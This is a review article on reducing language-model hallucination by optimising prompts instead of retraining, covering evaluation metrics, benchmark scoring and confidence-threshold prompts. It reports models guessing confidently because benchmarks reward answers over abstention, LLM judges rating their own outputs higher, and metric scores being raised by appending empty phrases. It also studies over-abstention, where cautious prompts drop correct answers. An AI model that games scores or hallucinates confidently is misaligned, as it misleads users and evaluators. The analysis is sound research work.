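# Reducing hallucination by optimising prompts instead of retraining: methods, results and the cost in relevance

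## What hallucination is, and what can be changed without retraining

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, computing the probability of every possible next fragment and picking one. The result usually reads well whether or not it is true. Researchers call a model's statement a hallucination when it is false about the world or unsupported by the text supplied to the model. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which answered incomplete clinical prompts with fluent but invented prescriptions.

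One way to reduce such statements in a finished model is to train it further, which changes its weights. The other is to keep the weights fixed and change what surrounds the user's request. In prompt optimisation, a program searches for this surrounding text, or for vectors that do the same job.

### Agreement with a source and agreement with the world

Factual consistency, which many papers call faithfulness, is agreement with the supplied text, while factuality is agreement with the world. Suppose a news article says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1935, but the bridge opened in 1937. A summary that repeats 1935 is faithful to the article but factually wrong. If the summary silently changes the date to 1937, it is factually correct but the article does not support it. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know whether it measures consistency or factuality.

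What counts as a hallucination usually depends on the task. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, studied summaries and document-based answers, and counted any output with information that the supplied context does not support as a hallucination. They assumed that the context always contains everything the model needs. In closed-book question answering, the model has no supplied context and relies only on what it learned in training, so its answers have to be judged on factuality.

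### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion weights, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The example suggests that simply telling a model not to guess may not be enough to stop it.

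Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a developer fits the model to a huge body of text by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. If q was one half, −log(q) is 0.69; if q was one hundredth, it is 4.6. Low cross-entropy requires probabilities that match real frequencies. If the training text mentions a person's birthday once or never, the model has little basis for preferring the right date to the 364 others, because no pattern links a name to a date. But it has ample evidence that a date belongs there, so it spreads its probability over dates and outputs one of them.

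Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. They consider the yes-or-no problem of telling valid outputs from errors, on a half-and-half mixture of valid text and randomly drawn errors, and they use the language model itself as the classifier: an output counts as valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous outputs, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies at that threshold. Training on cross-entropy tends to make δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, so a model that cannot separate right dates from wrong ones must output wrong ones. In one worked case, if a fifth of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least a fifth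 of them.

This does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, which is consistent with the bound because the program's δ is large. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger result, by Xu and colleagues, that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But they define hallucination as any mismatch with a reference function, so an abstention would seem to count as hallucination.

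Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models abstain so little because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores zero, so a developer who tunes a model for the benchmark tunes it to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstention, and the tenth used a rubric that might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with hallucinations in it.

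Human preferences also encourage hallucination. Many developers train a model to produce answers that people, or a second model imitating people, rate highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that this kind of training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

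Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model with probability p of being right should answer only when its expected score, p − 9(1 − p), is above zero, which means p above 0.9. They propose this for people who build benchmarks, but anyone can add the same instruction to a prompt for a model that is already trained. Whether it helps depends on whether the model's internal probabilities carry usable information about its errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false items, though Kalai and colleagues note that training after the pretraining stage can make a model less calibrated.

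The argument about guessing fits closed-book questions best. When a model summarises a text, the facts are in the prompt, so an invented fact doesn't come from filling a gap in its training data. Kalai and colleagues intend their analysis to cover such cases too, as errors by a model that is poor at the task. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt.

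### Figures for models deployed in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is an established test of factual recall. Its hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per hundred questions) of 46. This implies about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate near 70%.

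Argon's 4% hallucination rate comes with lower accuracy. At that rate it can give no more than about four wrong answers per hundred, yet it is missing from the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 46. Its accuracy can therefore be at most about 48%, some twenty points below Fable's. These numbers don't show how much of the gap is caution and how much is missing knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and net score of 54 work out at roughly 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per hundred, which suggests that the trade-off between hallucination and accuracy varies between models.

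Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on this 3,000-question test at 10% of the company's overall index and a low hallucination rate at a further 5%. This means one prominent leaderboard now gives models some credit for abstaining.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post of September 2026, lists a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably tests what the model states about itself, not facts about the world, because the post also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, and 12.2 is about three times 4.2. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the listed score changed to 2% for a while after launch and then returned to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that OpenAI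 had not published even the number of test items.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for ordinary factual errors, based on conversations in which users had flagged an earlier model's mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard cases should be much higher than in everyday use. All these tests concern facts about the world or the model, and none separately measures consistency with a supplied document.

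### Weights and prompt

The notation of Jones and colleagues separates what an operator, the person or company running the model for some purpose, can and cannot touch. Let θ stand for the model's weights and φ for the prompt component. For a user's input p,

output = f_θ(s_φ(p))

where s_φ combines the input with φ, and f_θ is the model that turns the combination into text. Jones and colleagues use φ for the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's input. The same letter can cover anything else an operator adds, such as a suffix (a short string appended to the prompt) or learned vectors. In a frozen model θ stays fixed. Prompt optimisation looks for a φ that improves some measured score, while fine-tuning looks for a new θ.

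How one searches for φ depends on how a model represents text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek-V3 processes its maker's name as D, EEP, SEE and K, which helps to explain the miscounted letters. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings are continuous, so one can change any of their numbers slightly and measure the effect, which is impossible with discrete tokens because nothing lies halfway between "only" and "never".

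The gradient gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the loss (the quantity to minimise) changes as that number increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. However, an optimiser can lower the loss by damaging other aspects of the system's behaviour. One guard against this is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. Jones and colleagues added a KL divergence term to their loss to keep the altered system's outputs close to the original's on a set of reference prompts.

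| Method | What it changes | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions, by hand or by program | The words in φ | Text |
| Searching for a suffix | A few tokens in φ | Usually gradients for the search; text to use the result |
| Learning a soft prompt | Vectors in φ that need not match any words | Gradients to learn it; embeddings to use it |
| Fine-tuning | θ | Weights and gradients, or a provider's tuning service |

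Most customers of a commercial model have text access, meaning their software can send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI sells this access to GPT-6 Astra through an interface called an API, at $10 per million input tokens. Text access is enough to optimise a prompt by trial and error. The customer writes several candidates, runs each on a batch of test inputs, scores the outputs, and then tries variations of the best one. Each score requires a batch of model calls, and the customer can't tell in advance which change of wording will help.

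An operator with embedding access can feed the model vectors instead of words, and so can use a soft prompt someone else has learned or look for one by trial and error. Commercial services rarely offer this. Gradient access, which papers call white-box access, normally means running an open model on one's own machines. It allows gradient descent on a soft prompt. It also speeds up the search for a suffix, because the program can use the gradient to choose which token swaps to try, although it still has to test the real tokens one by one.

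A suffix is easier to move between models than a soft prompt. It is text, so anyone can paste it into a model that accepts only text, though it may not work there. A soft prompt is tied to the embedding space of the model it was trained on.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Many operators cannot fine-tune their model because they do not hold its weights and the provider does not offer tuning. Operators who do hold the weights need suitable data and far more memory than running the model takes, and they have to repeat the training whenever they move to a newer model.

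A subtler worry about retraining is its side effects. Jones and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole model to hallucinate less on an artificial task could make it hallucinate more on real ones. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. A bad prompt can also do damage, but the operator can restore the model's original behaviour by deleting it. One copy of θ can also serve many purposes at once, such as drafting clinical reports under a φ with strict instructions about sources and answering trivia under a φ without them.

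Hallucination is easy to reduce if nothing else matters. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no factual errors, and a summary that copies the first sentence of its source contains only what the source supports. A search that scores prompts on consistency alone can drift towards outputs like these, which lack relevance because they leave out what the user asked for or what mattered in the source. The question is whether a prompt can raise consistency without making the output less useful. Most of the detailed experiments used open models of 7 to 14 billion weights, so the answer for larger deployed systems is partly extrapolation.

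## Measuring factual consistency, relevance and fluency

A prompt that raises factual consistency may make summaries less relevant or less fluent, so an operator has to measure each quality separately. Human raters can score a few hundred outputs, but a search that tries many prompts on many inputs needs automatic scores, which sometimes differ a good deal from a careful reader's.

### Four ratings for a summary

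*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of summaries that 16 models wrote for the same 100 news articles. Raters scored each summary from one to five on four dimensions. Consistency is whether the summary's facts match the article's, and relevance is whether it selects the important content. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and coherence is how well they fit together. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) defines relevance more fully, as whether the summary contains "all and only" the important aspects, so both padding and omissions should lower the score.

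One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. The experts gave a summary that described the incident as "caught on a manhole cover" 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. They gave another summary, which contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Crowd workers barely separated the two qualities, giving the first summary 3.4 for both and the second 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports agreement close to zero between annotators in earlier trials with all four dimensions, so its own study kept only coherence and consistency.

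### Overlap with a reference summary

The oldest automatic scores compare a summary with a reference, usually written by a person. ROUGE counts the words, or runs of words, that the two share. Its recall form divides this count by the number in the reference, so omissions lower the score. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, divides by the number in the output and penalises short outputs.

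If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1937" and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1935", four of the five words match and ROUGE on single words is 0.8, although the date is wrong. "Traffic first crossed the span in 1937" has the right date but scores only 0.6.

Fabbri and colleagues compared the metrics' rankings of the models with the experts' rankings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. ROUGE on single words had a tau of 0.53 with consistency and 0.41 with relevance. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, had taus of 0.15 and 0.24, and BLEU had 0.07 and 0.22. The metrics probably agree less with experts in ordinary use, because each article here had 11 references and most datasets have one. Small differences between taus mean little because only 16 models were ranked.

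A crude measure of copying, the average length of the passages a summary copies from its article, correlated with consistency better than most of the metrics did (tau = 0.65), but its tau with relevance was only 0.29. Copied text is hard to get wrong, so optimising prompts for consistency may well lead first to more copying.

References can also be bad. The experts gave one reference in the collection 2.0 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance, and it ended with an invitation to click for more Manchester United news. In *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023) had to work around a deeper problem with the XSum dataset. It uses each article's first sentence as the reference and the rest as the source, so a reference may contain facts that the source lacks. A model that keeps to the source then overlaps less with the reference.

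### Checking a summary against its source

A better test of consistency compares the summary with the source instead of the reference. One way is to estimate whether the source entails the summary, meaning that the summary must be true whenever the source is. Developers can train a fairly small model to estimate the probability of entailment for any pair of texts.

AlignScore uses a model built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on data from seven tasks, including paraphrase and fact verification. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences, then scores every sentence against every chunk. It keeps each sentence's highest score, since one supporting passage is enough, and averages these scores.

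Suppose the three sentences of a summary have best scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10. The average is 0.65, although the third sentence is almost certainly unsupported. Adding two sentences that score 0.95 each would raise the average to 0.77 without correcting the third.

SummaC works on smaller pieces of text, comparing each summary sentence with each source sentence. Its simplest version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages these scores, much as AlignScore does, while SummaC-Conv learns to turn the distribution of a sentence's scores into one number. MiniCheck scores a claim against a document directly. Its developers fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small Google model, on their own synthetic examples.

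A sentence may contain several facts, and only one of them may be wrong. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore uses a language model to split the output into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a body of evidence and calculates the share that the evidence supports. Min and colleagues measured factuality by checking biographies against Wikipedia. The same procedure measures consistency if the evidence is the document in the prompt.

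A factual consistency score depends on what the checker accepts as support. *RankJudge* (2026) uses a checking prompt in which paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as grounded, meaning supported by the reference document, but invented details do not. The prompt also tells the model to skip most claims that something is absent. The same outputs would score lower under a stricter prompt.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example useful for comparing methods. In the source, Philips sells over 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate Philips for a month, then let it keep trading. In the summary, Amazon makes record sales, is investigated and is ordered to stop operating. Checking atomic facts catches all three errors, though a verdict of "unsupported" on "the police ordered Amazon to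 cease operations" doesn't show whether the company or the order is wrong.

Counting entities takes less work. Software lists the names, places, dates and organisations in an output and counts each as grounded if it appears in the source, or ungrounded if not. Jones and colleagues used this method on their models' real outputs. The number of grounded entities gives a rough idea of how much the output conveys, and the ungrounded ones are likely inventions. But Amazon and the police both appear in the Philips article, so the software would find no ungrounded entities in a summary with three errors.

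An LLM judge uses a general model and a prompt in place of the specialised model. In Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, the judge receives a document, a user's request and a model's response. In one version of the prompt, it labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support (a greeting, for example), and gives a reason. A single ungrounded claim makes the whole response inaccurate, so a twenty-sentence answer with one invented figure scores 0 rather than the 0.95 it would get from averaging over sentences. Jacovi and colleagues used three judges from different companies because earlier research had shown that models tend to favour their own outputs. They found the same bias, with models rating their own outputs about 3% higher than those of other models.

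### Perplexity as a stand-in for fluency

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's cross-entropy under some language model. It is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 100 if every token has a probability of one hundredth. Garbled text usually contains improbable tokens, so a sudden rise in perplexity is a reasonable warning that a new prompt has damaged the model's prose.

Low perplexity is weak evidence of fluency. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, a language model gives the next repeat a high probability, so a repetitive summary can have a lower perplexity than a good one. Rare names and technical terms raise perplexity even in a well-written sentence. Perplexity also depends on which model supplies the probabilities, so values are rarely comparable between papers.

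LLM judges can rate fluency directly, but they have their own biases. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the two LLM judges rated fluency an average of 0.50 and 0.72 points lower than the human annotators did, and the gap varied between languages.

### Perfect consistency from useless summaries

None of the consistency measures asks whether a summary is any use. Take this short invented article:

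> The council met on Tuesday. It voted to close the Hale Street bridge because inspectors had found cracks in two supports. The bridge should reopen in March.

A reader would want to know about the closure, the cracks and the reopening date. Here are three possible summaries:

| Summary | Claims that the article supports | Key facts covered |
|---|---|---|
| The council met on Tuesday. | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
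| The article is about a bridge. | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| The council voted to close the Hale Street bridge after inspectors found cracks. It should reopen in May. | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The first summary copies a sentence and the second conveys almost nothing, yet both are fully consistent. Only the third is worth reading, but a strict judge fails it because one month is wrong.

FACTS Grounding deals with this through an eligibility check. The same three models judge whether each response adequately addresses the request, and a response that all three reject counts as inaccurate. One of the benchmark's examples is a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The response "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" agrees with the financial report but gives no reasons, so it is ineligible.

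The check lowered models' scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It catches only the worst cases, partly because Jacovi and colleagues required all three judges to agree that a response was ineligible. In their test on 450 labelled responses, each judge appears to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. A prompt that makes answers somewhat vaguer could therefore raise grounding scores, and the check would lower them only a little.

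A more demanding safeguard is to list the facts a good answer needs and count how many appear. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) checks whether the summary contains the key facts and whether the conversation supports the summary's facts. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) have human annotators list the essential facts for each question about an image, and an answer counts as accurate only if it covers them and contradicts nothing.

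Their results show that models can differ on the two halves of such a test. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided contradictions less often (58.8%) but covered the essential facts more often (67.7%). The two models were close on the combined measure, at 44.1% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator who cares more about one kind of failure can keep the two scores separate and compare prompts on a Pareto front, the set of options that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

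### Scoring answers and abstentions

Closed-book questions with short answers are easier to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that each have one indisputable answer. A language model compares each response with the right answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

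Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. Then

overall accuracy = c / (c + i + a)

conditional accuracy = c / (c + i)

Overall accuracy treats an abstention as no better than an error. Conditional accuracy ignores abstentions, so a model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 99 gets 100%. SimpleQA combines the two in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

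F = 2 / [(c + i + a)/c + (c + i)/c] = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first under its original prompt and then under a more cautious one that halves its errors:

| | Original prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (c) | 50 | 35 |
| Incorrect (i) | 50 | 25 |
| Abstained (a) | 0 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Conditional accuracy | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Harmonic mean (F) | 0.50 | 0.44 |
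| Correct minus incorrect | 0 | 10 |

The harmonic mean, F, falls because the cautious prompt also removed 15 right answers. Suppose a model gives c correct answers, i incorrect answers and a abstentions. If a prompt turns k answers into abstentions and a fraction r of them were right, the new score is (2c − 2rk) / (2c + 2i + a − k). The score rises only if r is less than half the old score, or c / (2c + 2i + a). Here that threshold is 0.25, but the model would have been right on 15 of the 40 questions it declined, or 0.375. Wei and colleagues warn that F favours guessing whenever a model is at least 50% sure. For a model that scores 0.50, guessing raises F whenever the model is more than 25% sure.

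Real models show the same effect. On SimpleQA, Claude 3 Haiku answered 19.6% of the questions wrong and GPT-4o mini 90.5%, yet GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher F, 8.6 against 8.2 on a scale of 100. Cheng and colleagues used the same formula in a newer closed-book test. GPT-5 mini abstained on about two thirds of the questions and got about 16% wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 64% wrong. Gemini still had the higher F, 31.4 against 24.2.

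Wei and colleagues also describe an alternative that subtracts p points for each wrong answer, which is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state in the question. In the last row of the table, where p = 1, the cautious prompt scores higher. The choice of p is somewhat arbitrary, but the operator has to decide explicitly how bad an error is, whereas the harmonic mean leaves that decision implicit in its formula.

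TruthfulQA, a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans with questions that invite common misconceptions, uses another pair of measures. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it tells the questioner something useful. "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative. Researchers often multiply the two rates, so a model that always abstains scores 1 × 0 = 0. A model that is truthful 90% of the time and informative 40% of the time scores 0.36, while one with rates of 60% and 95% scores 0.57. The product can mislead when the two qualities occur in different answers. If half of a model's answers are truthful but uninformative and the other half are informative but false, the product is 0.25, although no answer is both truthful and informative.

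### How well automatic checkers agree with people

Many recent papers report high agreement between LLM judges and people. *SimXAI* (2026) reports around 90% agreement on whether a chatbot's responses were faithful to the output of its tools. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the claims they both labelled, about as often as the judges agreed with each of them.

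When most outputs are fine, a useless judge can still agree with human labels most of the time. Jacovi and colleagues tested their judges on about 400 responses, about 85% of which people had labelled as grounded. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 85% of the time, yet it passed 94% of the ungrounded responses. With the best of seven prompts, it still passed 32% of them. The set-ups chosen for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 45% and 56%.

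These judges date from 2024, but the problem has outlasted them. Cheng and colleagues replaced them with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested the new pair on 320 other responses. At picking out ungrounded responses, the two had F1 scores of 50 and 46 out of 100. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged responses that really are ungrounded, and recall, the share of ungrounded responses that the judge flags.)

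Peisakhovsky and colleagues set a harder task, asking four large models to describe every inconsistency in a summary. The best reached an F1 of 0.67. The models often reported missing details as errors, despite instructions to check only what the summary contained. They also tended not to flag statements that were true but absent from the source, so a model used as a judge might well accept a summary that corrects a wrong date in its source.

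Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, measured this reliance on outside knowledge with altered Wikipedia articles. When the article was accurate, GPT-4o mini rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the article was false and the unsupported summary happened to be true, so that the consistent summary was not the factual one, the rate was still small, at 3.1%.

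Judges may also be better at detecting omissions than invented facts. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared a judge with two annotators on 741 facts from meeting summaries. The judge agreed with the annotators about as often as they agreed with each other on whether a summary was complete, but less often on whether its facts were faithful to the transcript. If this holds more widely, an operator can measure how much information a cautious prompt leaves out more reliably than how much it reduces hallucination.

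The human labels have errors too. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four benchmarks in which a summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is. On two of them, the human labels correlated better with the average of a judge model's sentence-by-sentence verdicts than with the strict rule, and this held for all five judge models. On the other two, it held for three of the five. The annotators seem to have labelled many summaries faithful when only most of their sentences were.

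Human review also supports the judges' findings. Zhang and colleagues took summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged the same sentence, and had an annotator reread the flagged sentences. Of these 78 sentences, 61 (about 78%) were unfaithful. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked an older dataset with a model's help and found errors in 128 of 500 summaries labelled "consistent". A metric that agrees closely with such labels may reflect the annotators' leniency.

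### Using one metric both to search and to evaluate

Searching for the best prompt makes measurement errors worse because it favours prompts whose scores are too high. Suppose 100 prompts are equally good, and the measured consistency of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest-scoring prompt will score about five points above its true consistency. Testing that prompt on new inputs removes this kind of error.

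Prompts for judges overfit in the same way. In the study of input that models do not believe, the researchers tuned a judge's prompt with DeepSeek V4 Pro on 540 outputs they had labelled by hand. DeepSeek's agreement with the labels was 0.555 on those outputs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.350 on 108 new outputs. The agreement of a second judge, Kimi, was 0.71 on both sets.

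Testing a prompt on new inputs doesn't reveal a systematic weakness in the metric. Ramprasad and Wallace added phrases without factual content, such as "the document discusses", to the ends of summaries. This raised the scores from SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one example, chosen to be striking, the AlignScore of a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 after they appended a statement that the summary matched the document. A search that used one of these metrics could find a prompt that produces such phrases, and the higher scores would carry over to new inputs. The additions hardly changed the scores from GPT-4o mini, used as a judge.

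Liu and colleagues' experiments show that a method can beat another on the metric it optimises and still do worse on other metrics, although the methods they compared change how a model picks its next word and leave the prompt alone. Lookahead drafts several continuations at each step and favours those with a high BS-Fact, a measure of how similar the summary's words are to the source's. Liu and colleagues' own method, CoBa-d, backs up and tries another word when the model gives a word a low probability or the word is unlike anything in the source. On one set of news articles, Lookahead scored higher than CoBa-d on BS-Fact (0.933 against 0.926) but lower on AlignScore (0.816 against 0.865) and FactCC, both trained consistency models. Lookahead still beat ordinary decoding on all three measures, so part of its gain carried over to metrics that it had not optimised.

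## Instructions in plain language, written by hand or found by automatic search

The simplest change an operator can make to a prompt is to add a sentence asking the model to be accurate. This takes almost no effort and requires only text access to the model, so an automatic search is worth running only if it finds better instructions than people can write by hand.

### Naming a trusted source

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) borrowed a device from journalism by adding phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to closed-book questions. They asked for an answer with an explanation and measured how much of the explanation was quoted from Wikipedia. Their measure, the QUIP-Score, is the share of the text's 25-character strings (about five words each) that occur somewhere in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own pages score 99.9%, and a random sample of other documents scores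 17%.

Quotation is only indirect evidence of truth. When Weller and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand, about a fifth of those with a QUIP-Score below 50% contained hallucinations, against 6% of those above 75%. Here are some of their results for ChatGPT on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA:

| Phrase after the question | QUIP-Score, NQ | Right answers, NQ | Right answers, TriviaQA |
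|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| "Respond by using information from Reddit in your response." | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

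The phrase that produced the most quotation raised accuracy by one point on one dataset and lowered it by one point on the other. Promising a direct quote raised the QUIP-Score slightly but lowered accuracy by five to eight points, perhaps because the model could not look anything up and imitated the style of a quotation. In one example, a smaller model had to complete Smokey the Bear's slogan, "Remember, only you can...". With the Wikipedia instruction, it wrongly answered "remember", though its explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia than it did without the instruction.

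Naming other sources also worked. On US tax cases, mentioning the tax code raised the QUIP-Score from 4.4% to 13.3% and accuracy from 52% to 55%. An operator can expect small gains in accuracy from a phrase like this, but should test several versions because similar wordings had opposite effects.

### Stating a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues suggested telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompt gave one point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and t points for an abstention, so answering paid only when the chance of being right was above t. Some prompts also had the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 short factual questions:

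| | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Abstention barely changed as the threshold t in the prompt increased, though it should have risen. Permission to abstain had a large effect even without a threshold, giving an abstention rate of 55%. The wording of the rule also mattered. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases gave rates of 10% and 35%.

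The extra line eliminated most wrong answers because it stopped the models from answering most questions. At t = 0.5, the models answered 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. To estimate how many they could have answered, Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct and calibrated the response on labelled questions. A program that applied the threshold to the calibrated response answered 46% of the questions, with 71% accuracy.

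Larger models do somewhat better. In a case study by Kalai and colleagues that Moon describes, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a model that always abstains. In another experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a threshold of only 10%.

A wording that works on one model can fail on another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used prompts that told models to pick an option in a multiple-choice test if their confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise to abstain by asking for help. The prompt used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Another model then wrote 20 paraphrases, and 13 of these produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%.

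More explicit advice does not necessarily help. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models stated their confidence and faced a penalty for errors. Adding a sentence that told them to use this confidence to decide whether to abstain barely changed abstention rates. *I-CALM* (2026) combines a system message about norms with a user prompt that states the payoffs and asks for a confidence score. According to Moon, models in its experiments responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

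Even training a model on confidence thresholds can fail to make it follow them. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that put randomly chosen thresholds in the training prompts. The model's hallucination rate stayed largely the same whatever threshold the prompt stated. An operator of a small open model can therefore use the instruction's wording to make the model abstain more, but can't rely on the stated threshold to set the error rate.

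### Asking for short answers

Operators often ask for brief answers to save money or reading time. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* describes part of Phare, the Paris testing firm's benchmark for factual accuracy, resistance to misinformation, debunking and reliable use of tools. According to the technology news site DIGIT, Giskard found that asking for concise answers made most of the models less reliable and, in the worst cases, reduced resistance to hallucination by 20%.

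A likely reason is that correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. If a user asks why a bridge opened in 1935 when it actually opened in 1937, a one-line answer has little room to dispute the date. Expressing doubt also takes words. Moon found that asking for a short reply cut the average abstention rate from 20% to 9% at t = 0.75. Adding a sentence to the prompt that allows the model to reject the question might offset this, although neither experiment tested it.

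### Repeating sentences from the source

One simple idea for reducing hallucination in summaries is to put important sentences in the prompt twice. Jaaouine and King (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, a pilot study of six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Each model summarised the abstracts of eight yeast biotechnology papers using each of seven prompts, for a total of 336 summaries.

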